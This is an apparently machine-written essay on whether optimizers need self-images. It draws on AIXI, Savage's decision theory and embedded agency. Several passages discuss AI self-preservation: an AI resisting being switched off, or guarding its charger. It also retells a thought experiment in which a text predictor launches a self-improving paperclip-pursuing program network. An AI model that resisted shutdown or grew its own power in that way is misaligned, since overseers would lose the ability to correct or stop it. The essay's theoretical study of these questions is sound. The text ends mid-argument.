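# Does an optimizer need a self-image, and how would it differ from a human one?

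## Optimization, world-models and three kinds of self-representation

An optimizer is anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. People do this by comparing courses of action, picking one and carrying it out, usually while picturing themselves as someone with a body, a past, a character and a reputation to keep. Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether steering requires such a picture or whether it is a peculiarity of the creatures that steer. A further question is how closely another optimizer's picture would resemble a human one. Waser, in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, calls an intentional self necessary for answering questions about meaning and understanding, and treats its likeness to a human self as an early design decision. Others think an optimizer can do without a self. The question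 is difficult partly because "self-image" covers several different things, which the example of a delivery robot helps to distinguish. Suppose the robot is one of forty on a university campus and has to take a parcel from the depot to the library.

### What counts as an optimization process

The broad notion of optimization comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls how he stopped taking the human mind as his starting point for thinking about intelligence. He compared human intelligence, natural selection, and a fictional device that constrains the future by a brute physical effect, and concluded that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of the possible. He distrusted the word "goal" here because it makes people imagine an agent that wants something, and the fictional device wants nothing.

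In a companion essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures this squeezing in bits. He ranks the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total. The optimization power is the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. Suppose the robot's parcel could end up in any of eight equally weighted places, ranked from the library desk down to the river. If it ends up in the second-best place, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, so the fraction is a quarter and the process has exerted two bits. If it reaches the desk, the process has exerted three bits.

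*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead focuses on how a system responds to interference. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example, because it still rolls to the bottom after a sideways push, but a barrier will stop it. With a robot added to get the ball down, the combined system can cope with the barrier too. Balls on a busy billiard table do not qualify, because a nudge of a few inches changes where they come to rest.

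An *optimization process* is any process that reliably pushes the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. The requirement that the set be small comes from Yudkowsky's account, and the requirement of reliability comes from Flint's.

### World-models, utility functions and expected utility

The delivery robot steers in a more specific way than a ball does. In Yudkowsky's picture, such a system takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions. Between the two are a *world-model*, which the agent uses to predict what will happen, including what would follow from each possible action, and a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An engineer can change either one separately. With a different utility function, the same machinery steers somewhere else, a property Flint calls retargetability.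 He notes that changing a few memory registers will send a robot to a new destination, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells.

Expected utility theory combines the two components into a rule for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

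Here $A$ is an act, $O$ is the set of possible outcomes and $o$ is any one of them. $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, and $P_A(o)$ is its probability supposing the agent chooses $A$. The sign $\sum$ means that we multiply these two numbers for each outcome and add up the results, which gives the act's *expected utility*. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

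Suppose the robot can take the road, which is slow but certain, or a footbridge, which is quick but probably closed.

| | Bridge closed (probability 0.6) | Bridge open (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road | parcel arrives in the afternoon (5) | parcel arrives in the afternoon (5) |
| Take the footbridge | parcel does not arrive today (0) | parcel arrives in the morning (10) |

The road has an expected utility of 5 and the footbridge has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot should take the road. The encyclopedia entry uses these numbers for a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and then changes them. With the new numbers, a morning delivery has a utility of 8, an afternoon delivery 4 and no delivery 2. The outcomes are still in the same order, but the footbridge now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for the road, so the robot should take the footbridge. Utilities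 therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never affects a choice, but other changes can.

The interpretation of $P_A(o)$ is disputed in a way that matters for self-representation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey read it as an ordinary conditional probability, $P(A \text{ and } o)/P(A)$, so the robot needs a probability that it will take the footbridge. Spohn and Levi objected that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts while it is still deciding between them. On Savage's reading, the agent adds up the probabilities of the states of the world in which the act would lead to the outcome, so it doesn't need to predict its own choice. The two readings give the same probability in the footbridge case, because the robot's choice of route is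 no evidence about whether the bridge is open.

Jeffrey's and Savage's readings favour different choices when something in the world depends on a prediction of the choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time puts a million dollars in the closed box only if she expects the agent to leave the open one. Jeffrey's reading favours leaving the open box, while Savage's favours taking both.

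No symbol in the formula stands for the agent, and the utilities do not have to concern the agent's own welfare. Expected utility theory allows a person to prefer giving money to charity over a lavish dinner, or to prefer dying over letting her child die. The robot's utilities concern a parcel. But $A$ is always a particular agent's act, so a comparison of robot 17's routes is of little use to robot 23.

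### Three things that "self-image" can mean

*Self-image* is the general word for whatever an agent represents about itself. The simplest kind is *self-locating information*, which identifies the agent within the world-model and so identifies which sensors and movements are its own. Even if the robot has a perfect map of the campus, showing all forty robots with their charge and their parcels, it cannot use the map until it also has the information that it is robot 17. Its camera shows the view from robot 17's position, and a command to its left wheel will turn only robot 17. An engineer could build this information in without storing it as a sentence, by having the robot draw every map with itself at the centre.

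A *self-model* is a predictive description of the agent's own body, program, goals or future choices. Suppose the robot has 30 per cent of its charge left, and the road to the library would use 20 per cent and the footbridge 8. The robot uses a small self-model when it predicts that taking the road would leave it with 10 per cent at the library. A richer self-model might include the four seconds that its route planner takes to run, or the fact that it turns back for the depot whenever its charge falls below 15 per cent, which would stop it from reaching the library by road. A human dispatcher could hold the same description of robot 17. To use the description in its own choices, the robot also needs self-locating information, in this case that it is robot 17. Without that information, it could predict robot 17's battery correctly and still have no reason to change its own route.

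The *self-concept* is the human kind of self-image. It represents the self as an owner of choices with a character, a history and a moral worth. If the robot had a self-concept, it could take pride in being punctual. It would still predict that it will arrive at four minutes past ten, but it would also see the four minutes as a personal failing and treat its long run of prompt deliveries as a record to live up to. It might even choose the road because that is what a punctual robot would do.

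In people, a self-concept of this sort could shape choices in ordinary ways. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert describes a standing representation of one's commitments, history and personality traits. Nobody can examine every option, so people often settle for one that is good enough, and Rupert suggests that an option may pass as good enough because it fits the story they have of themselves. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives a similar example, in which a dieter is about to eat a single fifty-calorie cookie but gives it up after considering what being the kind of person who eats it would lead to.

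An agent can have self-locating information without having a self-concept. The robot can know which dot on the map it is, and even forecast its battery level to the nearest per cent, without any pride, shame or sense of moral worth. So even if every agent must be able to tell its own wheels from another robot's, it does not follow that every agent must think of itself as a person does. That stronger conclusion needs a further premise and a justification for it.

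### Being a self and representing one

All three kinds of self-image are representations. Having one is different from being a self, in the sense of having a boundary and maintaining it. A tree closes over a wound in its bark without, as far as anyone can tell, having any description of a tree. Similarly, if the robot had a simple switch that turned it towards the charging station when the voltage dropped, it would keep itself running without forecasting its battery level. If it had an excellent forecast but no tendency to recharge, it would accurately predict its own shutdown and still run out of power.

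Rupert makes a related distinction in human psychology between two candidates for the self: a subsystem that keeps a person's running biography, and the cognitive system as a whole. Daniel Dennett compared the biography-keeping subsystem to a public relations department, since part of its work is to give other people acceptable reasons for what the person does. Rupert tentatively prefers the whole system, because the biography-keeping parts only ever produce behaviour together with many others. He applies this to people who sincerely profess egalitarian views about race yet show bias when they have to sort words and faces at speed. In his opinion, their true self is the entire collection of mechanisms that produces both responses, and neither response reveals it. If he is right, a person's self-concept can be badly wrong about her actual self.

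### The agent's account of a decision and an observer's

The same gap appears when somebody asks why an agent acted as it did. Rupert imagines a student who explains that she chose music school because she has always loved music. This may be true, but the option may also have come to mind because some other part of her associates being a musician with being attractive to potential partners. Likewise, the robot might report that it took the road to protect its punctuality record, while an engineer who reads the logs finds that the planner had lost contact with the sensor on the footbridge.

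According to *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, expected utility theory is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not itself a procedure to follow. A rational agent acts as if she maximized expected utility, but she need not see herself as doing so or even have the concept. Theorists disagree about what the utilities describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, on which preferences merely represent choice behaviour, with the view of most philosophers and decision theorists, on which a preference is a judgment that explains the behaviour. If the philosophers are right, something in the agent must correspond to the preferences an observer ascribes to it.

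An observer's description of something as an optimizer can also be so easy to produce that it explains nothing. In the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one commenter said that a program that outputs A and B in turn forever does not maximize utility. Another replied with a utility function that assigns 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. Yudkowsky sets a stricter test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Describing a thing as an optimizer has to shorten the total description of what it does, and no simpler description may work as well. A coin that always lands heads fails, because saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to the simpler description. The delivery robot passes, because an observer who cannot predict its next swerve can still predict that the parcel will reach the library.

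### Four positions and three questions

One view is that an optimizer needs no self-image, because it can choose actions with only a world-model and a utility function. Another is that an *embedded agent*, one that is physically part of the world it models and acts on, must model itself, because its own body and computations are among the things it has to predict. A third is that agency consists in maintaining a self, so only something that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings can act. A fourth is that the self-concept in particular is a product of human brains, and that an optimizer with a different origin need not have one. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone can think that a robot must predict its own battery level and also that pride in being punctual is peculiar to humans.

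They differ first on what explains a decision. The robot's probabilities and utilities may fully explain why it took the road, or a complete explanation may also need to include how the robot represented itself.

It is also unclear whether human moral self-understanding fits the expected-utility picture. Many duties people recognize are *agent-relative*, meaning that their content mentions the person who holds them, as in "that I not lie" rather than "that there be fewer lies". A woman who refuses to tell one lie, even to prevent five lies by other people, cares about who does the lying. Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function over outcomes can capture that concern or only reproduce the choices it leads to.

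The last question is an empirical one about what self-models researchers find in machines, and whether any of them goes beyond robot 17's battery forecast towards something like the robot's pride.

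## The view that an optimizer needs no self-image

The case that an optimizer needs no self-image starts from processes that could not have one, such as natural selection. In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He thought of the two as opposites, because selection blindly tries everything out in reality, whereas a person looks ahead and tries things out in imagination. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that his picture of artificial intelligence looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers. He later considered this a poor excuse, and compared it to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers because birds have them.

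A device in a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was writing changed his mind. He had seen only a contrast between selection and human intelligence, but adding the device as a third example made him ask what all three had in common. The device was something like an Outcome Pump, whose effect works across time. If the effect guarantees some event C, it also guarantees an earlier event B that leads to C, and a still earlier event A that leads to B. If the device guaranteed that the delivery robot's parcel would be in the library at noon, somebody or something would have to carry it through the door a little earlier, and pick it up before that, even though no part of the device looks for a courier.

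Human intelligence has a self-image, but natural selection and the Outcome Pump do not. Natural selection has no place to store a description of itself, and the Outcome Pump is a regularity in the physics of a fictional world. If either of these two is an optimization process, then optimization in general does not require a self-image.

This conclusion is fairly weak, because one example is fictional and neither optimizer compares possible actions before acting. Someone who thinks self-images are necessary can accept both examples and say that only optimizers that plan need one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) allows that a highly intelligent optimization process could exist with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, but he doesn't describe a design. A better test is a planner whose workings somebody has written out in full.

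### AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes such a planner. He calls it AIXI, and it is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. This goes on for $m$ cycles, and AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can. It chooses each action by the rule below, in which $e_i$ stands for the observation and the reward of cycle $i$ together:

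$$\text{chosen action}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q\in Q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI is not given a description of its environment, so it considers every computer program $q$ that might be producing its observations and rewards. A universal computer, one that can run any program, takes $q$ and a list of actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs in the set $Q$, which are those that print one particular sequence of observations and rewards for a given list of actions. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more.

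The square bracket adds up the future rewards. The sums to its left average over what the environment might send back, and the maximizations pick the best action at each step. The two alternate because AIXI will see the result of each action before it takes the next. The "arg max" picks the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, drops every program whose prediction turned out wrong, and starts again.

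Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can take action L or action R. Only two programs still fit its experience, one 2 bits long and the other 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, and dividing each by the total of 3/8 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

| | First program (weight 2/3) | Second program (weight 1/3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action L | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Action R | 0 | 3 | 1 |

AIXI chooses R because its value is 1, compared with 2/3 for the alternative. Neither program contains any information about AIXI. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes such a program as taking the first action as input, returning the first perception, taking the second action, and so on. The programs in the table would return the same rewards if a person, rather than AIXI, had entered R.

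AIXI also assigns no probability to its own actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the last sum in the formula as an extension of Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting a sequence, with actions added. Solomonoff's method weighs programs that print the whole sequence, while AIXI weighs programs that take the actions as given and print only the perceptions. AIXI therefore avoids the difficulty that Spohn and Levi raised about an agent who predicts her own choice while still making it.

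To test whether an agent needs a self-image to deal with its own ignorance, for example by trying something out in order to learn, we can add a third action, S, which gives a reward of 1.2 under both programs. With one cycle left, AIXI takes S, because 1.2 is more than 1. With two cycles left, taking S twice would give 2.4 but no information about which program is running. If AIXI starts with R, the first reward reveals the program. Under the first program it gets 0 and then switches to S for 1.2, and under the second it gets 3 twice. The expected total is 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × 6 = 2.8, so AIXI now starts with R. It gives up a higher expected immediate reward for information, although its ignorance appears in the calculation only as the two weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that exploring raises AIXI's expected reward in the long run, so the agent explores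 without needing a separate reason to.

AIXI cannot include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all programs and no program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes only one assumption about the environment, that it comes from a computable distribution, and names AIXI's incomputability as the model's major drawback.

A hypothesis can still describe AIXI's body. Hutter imagines AIXI controlling ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with a reward that depends partly on the battery level. AIXI could learn that walking drains the battery, just as it might learn that rain follows dark clouds. A hypothesis could even contain a good approximation of AIXI, perhaps as an opponent in a game. But it would still receive AIXI's actions as input from outside, and no hypothesis would treat them as the result of a computation inside the world. For the same reason,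 AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, a main complaint of those who think an optimizer must model itself.

AIXI has some self-image in the broad sense. Its setup fixes which actions and observations belong to it, which gives it built-in self-locating information, like a robot that draws every map with itself at the centre. The formula also includes AIXI's later choices, as later maximizations. These resemble a small self-model because they describe what AIXI will do in the future, but AIXI has not inferred them from evidence. The formula assumes that AIXI will go on maximizing, and no observation could make it less confident of that. AIXI therefore cannot learn from experience that it tends to give up on plans within a few days, as a person can.

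AIXI's success is good evidence that a planner can do without a self-model when its environment cannot affect its computation. *From AGI to ASI* still treats AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. But all of these environments receive the agent's actions from outside, so the score doesn't measure how an agent performs in a world that also runs its computation. Hutter reports that a computable approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These games have the same limit, since a ghost in Pacman that catches the figure on the screen cannot affect the program that moves it. Hutter asks whether AIXI is self-aware, in the technical sense of having and using a model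 of its own algorithm, and leaves the question open.

### Savage's chooser

Decision theory left the chooser out of its model of the world long before AIXI did. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) defines the world as the object a person is concerned about, and a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

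His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The world in this example is the sixth egg, which has two possible states, good and rotten. If the cook breaks the egg into the bowl, she gets either a six-egg omelet or five ruined eggs. If she breaks it into a saucer first, she has a saucer to wash but gets at least a five-egg omelet. If she throws it away, she gets a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. To choose, she needs to know how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much she minds each result, but she doesn't need a theory of how she makes up her mind.

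The cook does appear in the consequences, since she is the one who eats or washes up. Savage suggests calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", but he lets them involve anything the person could care about, including the well-being of others and the will of God. A consequence therefore need not include a picture of the person, let alone a judgment of her character.

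Savage doesn't need a forecast of the cook's later choices either. If a rotten egg ruins the omelet, she will have to decide what to eat instead, and Savage builds that decision into the original act. Her options become complete plans, such as "break into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and she chooses among them at the start. He admits that this is ridiculous if taken to the extreme, because nobody can plan even a picnic in every detail. People have to isolate small problems and solve those, and he could not formulate general rules for choosing which. A cook who wonders whether the egg is worth another minute's thought is thinking about her own limits, and Savage's table for the egg problem doesn't include that choice.

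Leaving the chooser out requires an assumption. *States and Eventualities* argues that a state in this kind of theory is really an "eventuality", which the theory implicitly assumes to be independent of the process by which we observe someone's preferences. This is harmless in the kitchen example, since the cook's leaning towards using the egg does not make it go bad. The assumption becomes harder to keep as the world gets bigger. Savage's largest example of a world is the entire history of the universe. He is wary of it because it is vague, but it also leaves the cook nothing to choose, since a complete history would already include her breaking the egg. Savage's framework therefore supports the view that a chooser can decide well without representing herself, as long as she can treat her own choosing as separate from the things she is uncertain about.

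### Survival without self-regard

Even an optimizer whose only goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to stay in one piece, because a destroyed robot delivers nothing. Yudkowsky (2001) argues in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that the robot can have this reason without valuing itself. He says a generic goal system aims for a future that contains an effective entity with the same goals, whether or not that entity is the original system. An entity with the same goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do just as well. On this view, survival is useful because it is a simple way to make sure that some entity has those goals.

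Suppose delivery robot 17 reaches a flooded underpass with robot 23 waiting on the other side. If robot 17 turns back, it survives, and the parcel has a 0.7 chance of reaching the library. If it wades through and hands the parcel over, it will short-circuit, but the parcel's chance rises to 0.9. With a utility of 10 for delivery and nothing else at stake, wading through scores 9 and turning back scores 7, so robot 17 sacrifices itself. Now suppose robot 23 would take the parcel back to the depot. Wading through then scores 0, so robot 17 turns back and protects itself. The same utility function leads to both choices, and it contains no term for robot 17's survival.

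Yudkowsky's version still seems to include one kind of self-image. He says that a generic system would judge other entities by how similar their goals are to its own. To compare them, the system would need a description of its own goals, which is a self-model by the definition used here. But robot 17 doesn't need to make that comparison. It only has to predict what robot 23 will do with the parcel and evaluate how good the result would be. A description of its own goals would be a useful shortcut when robot 17 knows too little about robot 23 to predict its behavior.

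According to Bostrom, many agents that place no final value on survival would still have instrumental reasons to survive. But he too thinks keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental, particularly for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. He compares a population of such agents to a "functional soup", because they might share memories and skills so freely that it would be better to count goals than individuals.

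The argument does not cover every goal. Yudkowsky points out that once an agent has achieved something that no later event can undo, it has no reason to keep going. An agent whose goal is to shut itself down never has a reason to keep going. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. That agent needs to represent itself, because its goal is about itself.

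Self-preservation is thus poor evidence of self-regard. *The Selfish Machine* distinguishes instrumental self-preservation from the selfishness that natural selection might produce in AI systems, but the two could be hard to tell apart. A delivery robot that guards its charger might be doing so to keep making deliveries or to preserve itself for its own sake. One test would be to offer a more reliable replacement with the same goals and see whether the robot still resists being switched off.

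Later in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, though, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can rewrite its own code needs one kind of self-image. For a design feature to last through repeated rewriting, he says, the AI's self-image must describe the feature and the AI must see it as desirable. Otherwise the AI may delete it as dead code. In the terms used here, this self-image is a detailed self-model. So the 2001 position is that an optimizer can do without self-regard, but needs an accurate description of itself if it redesigns itself.

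### Powerful optimizers that are not persons

In "Nonsentient Optimizers", published on 27 December 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether people could build a powerful AI that was definitely not a person. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, the essay discusses the case for AIs that their makers could know were neither conscious nor people, which would simplify a lot of ethical issues. Yudkowsky's strongest reason was that programmers can always make a nonsentient system sentient later, but they cannot undo the creation of a new kind of person.

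This project makes sense only if something can be a strong optimizer without being a person. The essay treats that as a hope, since the summary adds the condition that we could "pull it off". *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* offers some support by claiming that, for almost any logically consistent property, there is a possible mind that has it. If so, anyone who thinks a powerful optimizer without a self-concept is impossible should be able to identify the contradiction. Whether engineers could find such a mind, or recognize it if they did, is a separate question.

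The essay also raises the possibility that an AI that predicts people well might do so with models so detailed that the models are themselves people. The AI could then contain many self-concepts while having none of its own. When the delivery robot predicts that a proud dispatcher will refuse to admit a mistake, its world-model represents pride as a fact about the dispatcher. Finding a self-concept inside an optimizer would therefore not show whose it is.

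*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes the separation further with a thought experiment about a text predictor that has no wants, no memory between runs and no true sense of self. A user asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor replies with a short program. The program prompts the predictor for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the story's worst version, this grows into a huge network of programs that improve one another and pursue paperclips relentlessly. The predictor gave its answer because it was a good one, and the essay locates the danger in this ability to find good answers.

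The story is an argument about what could happen, not a report of an experiment, but it illustrates well how optimization could begin without a self-image. The predictor's only information about itself is a line in its instructions saying that it is a language model, and it even has to guess the name of the command that runs it. As the network grows, its programs inspect the computers they are running on, record what their subprograms produce, and detect that they are parts of a system that should be better coordinated. By the time the system is formidable, it has a self-model, but still nothing resembling pride or shame.

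### Roko's objections

In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and gave Roko's own mind as an example. Another commenter, Shane, replied that he would say the opposite, that not every optimization process counts as a mind, and that Roko's mind surely did try to steer the future towards outcomes Roko preferred. Roko agreed, but said that although any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future, many don't have a utility function whose expected value they maximize.

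Another participant in the discussion supported Roko by pointing out that a mind might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. Savage had considered cases like this and treated them as mistakes. When he noticed such a circle in his own preferences, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of them. But Savage was giving advice about how to choose, which does not show that people choose that way. Yudkowsky conceded the point about people, writing that humans are "hacks" and that he did not regard them as expected-utility maximizers.

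Conceding that not all minds are optimizers does little to weaken the view that an optimizer needs no self-image, because that view is only about what optimizers require. The concession may even support it, since if people are not expected-utility maximizers, their reliance on self-images is weak evidence that a maximizer would need one.

Roko's other objection is more serious because it could make the idea of a utility maximizer empty. Shane had supplied a utility function for the program that alternates between A and B. Roko replied that the original claim was about utility functions over states of the universe at a single time. If the function can range over whole histories, every agent trivially maximizes something, because Shane's trick works for whatever the agent did. A program that prints twenty letters, each A or B, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible histories, and there is a utility function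 of this kind for each one.

A commenter named Carl asked who had ever proposed restricting utility to single moments. Even a hedonistic utilitarian values pleasure, which takes time. Shane added that textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, routinely define utility over histories. Roko conceded that a closer look at the literature might have been warranted.

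Roko's point about triviality still holds, even though Carl and Shane were right that utility functions normally cover histories. If any behaviour at all counts as maximizing utility, then a brick is an optimizer whose goal is to stay where it is. "An optimizer needs no self-image" would then be true of the brick but uninformative about planners. The claim is interesting only if we can specify the utility function without first looking at what the agent does. AIXI passes this test because its rewards come from the environment and its formula then determines what it must do. In the one-cycle case with two actions, an agent that took L would not be AIXI. A function made up afterwards to fit twenty random letters fails because specifying the right history takes twenty bits, as many as writing down the letters. Yudkowsky's test of a shorter description was meant to catch the same fault.

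Roko also objected that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become expected-utility maximizers, and nobody in the discussion produced any. One commenter expected AIs to come closer to the ideal over time, because they would have more resources and waste less of them, and because irrational AIs would sell poorly. Another thought the first advanced AI would be a mass of hacks that happened to work, full of old code that it found hard to remove. This commenter argued that a neat maximizer that always wins in the end would need infinite computing power, and its computing would have to have no effect on the outside world. AIXI meets both conditions by definition. The delivery robot's route planner takes four seconds to run, and in that time the battery drains a little and somebody may close the footbridge, so the robot meets neither condition.

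## The view that an optimizer inside its world must model itself

The delivery robot's four seconds of planning matter because the planner runs on an onboard computer that draws on the same battery as the wheels. Savage's cook could treat her deliberation as separate from the egg, and AIXI's environment cannot affect AIXI's calculation. But a physical machine's body and computations help determine what happens next, so it seems that a machine that predicts the world well would have to predict itself too.

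### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the contrast through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he picks the presses that lead to the most reward. He may explore to find out which game it is, but he never has to think about his own brain and can treat himself as an unchanging atom.

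Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, with no fixed screen or controller between her and the rest of it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She can alter herself, for better or worse. She is also made of the same sort of parts as her surroundings, so whatever can damage them might damage her. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as a good theory of Alexei and want an equally good theory of Emmy.

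Even the word "choose" is harder to explain for Emmy. Alexei chooses by comparing the outputs that different inputs would produce, but Emmy's world takes no inputs. Her action is one more fact about that world, and since she takes only one action, it is unclear what she is comparing it with.

The delivery robot is in Emmy's position, but an engineer could treat it like Alexei for most of the day, because the best route to the library rarely depends on how the planner works. To show that the robot must model itself, we need cases where it chooses badly because it left itself out of its model.

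### The anvil problem

The best-known case is the anvil problem, named after an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer because its model doesn't include what would go wrong. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the underlying assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI believes that its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

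Suppose a lever at the depot sends the parcel down a chute to the library at once, which is worth 10, while delivering it by road is worth 8. Pulling the lever also has a 0.1 chance of dropping a crate on the robot's computer. The robot has nine more deliveries to make this week, worth 8 each, or 72 in all.

| | Robot takes its later choices for granted | Robot counts the risk to its computer |
|---|---|---|
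| Pull the lever | 10 + 72 = 82 | 10 + 0.9 × 72 = 74.8 |
| Take the road | 8 + 72 = 80 | 8 + 72 = 80 |

The two robots have the same utility function, but the one that leaves its computer out of its world-model pulls the lever, while the one that includes it takes the road.

AIXI could in principle consider a hypothesis on which the camera goes dark and the rewards stop after the crate falls, whatever AIXI does next. That would be enough to keep it away from the lever, but it would struggle to find evidence for such a hypothesis because it has survived every moment of its past. Seeing a crate crush robot 9 would help a lot if AIXI could infer that its own choices come from a similar computer, but none of its hypotheses allows that.

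Damage that changes the agent's choices without ending them is even harder for AIXI to account for. If the crate left the robot running but made it tip every later parcel into the river, AIXI's formula could not count the loss, because the formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step.

### Why a self-model has to be smaller than the agent

If leaving the agent out of the model is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to include it, but the model cannot include every detail of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself. For example, a toy robot with 8 bits of memory can be in 256 different states. Telling those states apart takes 8 bits, so an exact self-description would fill the memory and leave no room for a map, data about a parcel, or the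 planner that would use the description.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a related formal result for an automaton inside an environment that can simulate any algorithm. The environment's rules carry out the automaton's computation. The automaton's number of internal states then limits its capacity, and therefore the behaviour it can produce.

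This limit applies to a complete description of the agent's state. A program can contain its own source code, through a trick called quining, and the code may be short compared with the memory the program uses. But the robot can have its own code without knowing what the code will do. If it tried to predict its route by running a full copy of its planner, the copy would start by running another copy, and so on forever. At some point the self-model has to use a rougher description, such as "the planner takes four seconds and usually picks the shorter route".

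A self-prediction can also make itself false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Similarly, a robot that always avoids the route it predicts it will take can never make a definite prediction that comes true.

One remedy is to randomize. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. A reflective oracle answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. For the contrary robot, it could answer "road" half the time, and the robot would take the road half the time. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI built on these oracles, partly because a computable procedure can approach such an oracle's answers in the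 limit. But they consider this version seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Treating oneself as a black box

An agent might avoid these difficulties by treating itself as a black box. The delivery robot would model the streets, the weather and the other robots, but not the inner workings of its own planner. This is a good objection to the claim that an embedded agent needs a detailed self-model, since those workings make no difference to most deliveries.

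Even so, the robot needs a small self-model that roughly links its inputs to its outputs. If it cannot predict whether it will recharge when its battery is low, it cannot predict where it will be at noon, or anything else that depends on where it is.

A robot that always treated itself as a black box would also be unable to use some evidence. Suppose an engineer gives it a diagnostic report saying that its memory fails above 40 degrees. If the robot never models its own insides, it cannot use the report to decide whether to wait in the sun. A more sensible robot would start by treating itself as a black box, then model its insides when it received evidence about them. The objection therefore shows that an embedded optimizer needs only a rough self-model that it can extend.

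### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also interfere with a decision. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. If the agent is certain it will take the ten, taking the five has probability zero. The conditional probability of any result, given that it takes the five, is then 0/0, which is undefined. This is an extreme version of the problem Spohn and Levi saw in predicting one's own choice.

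Using proofs instead of probabilities leads to a stranger failure. Suppose the agent knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

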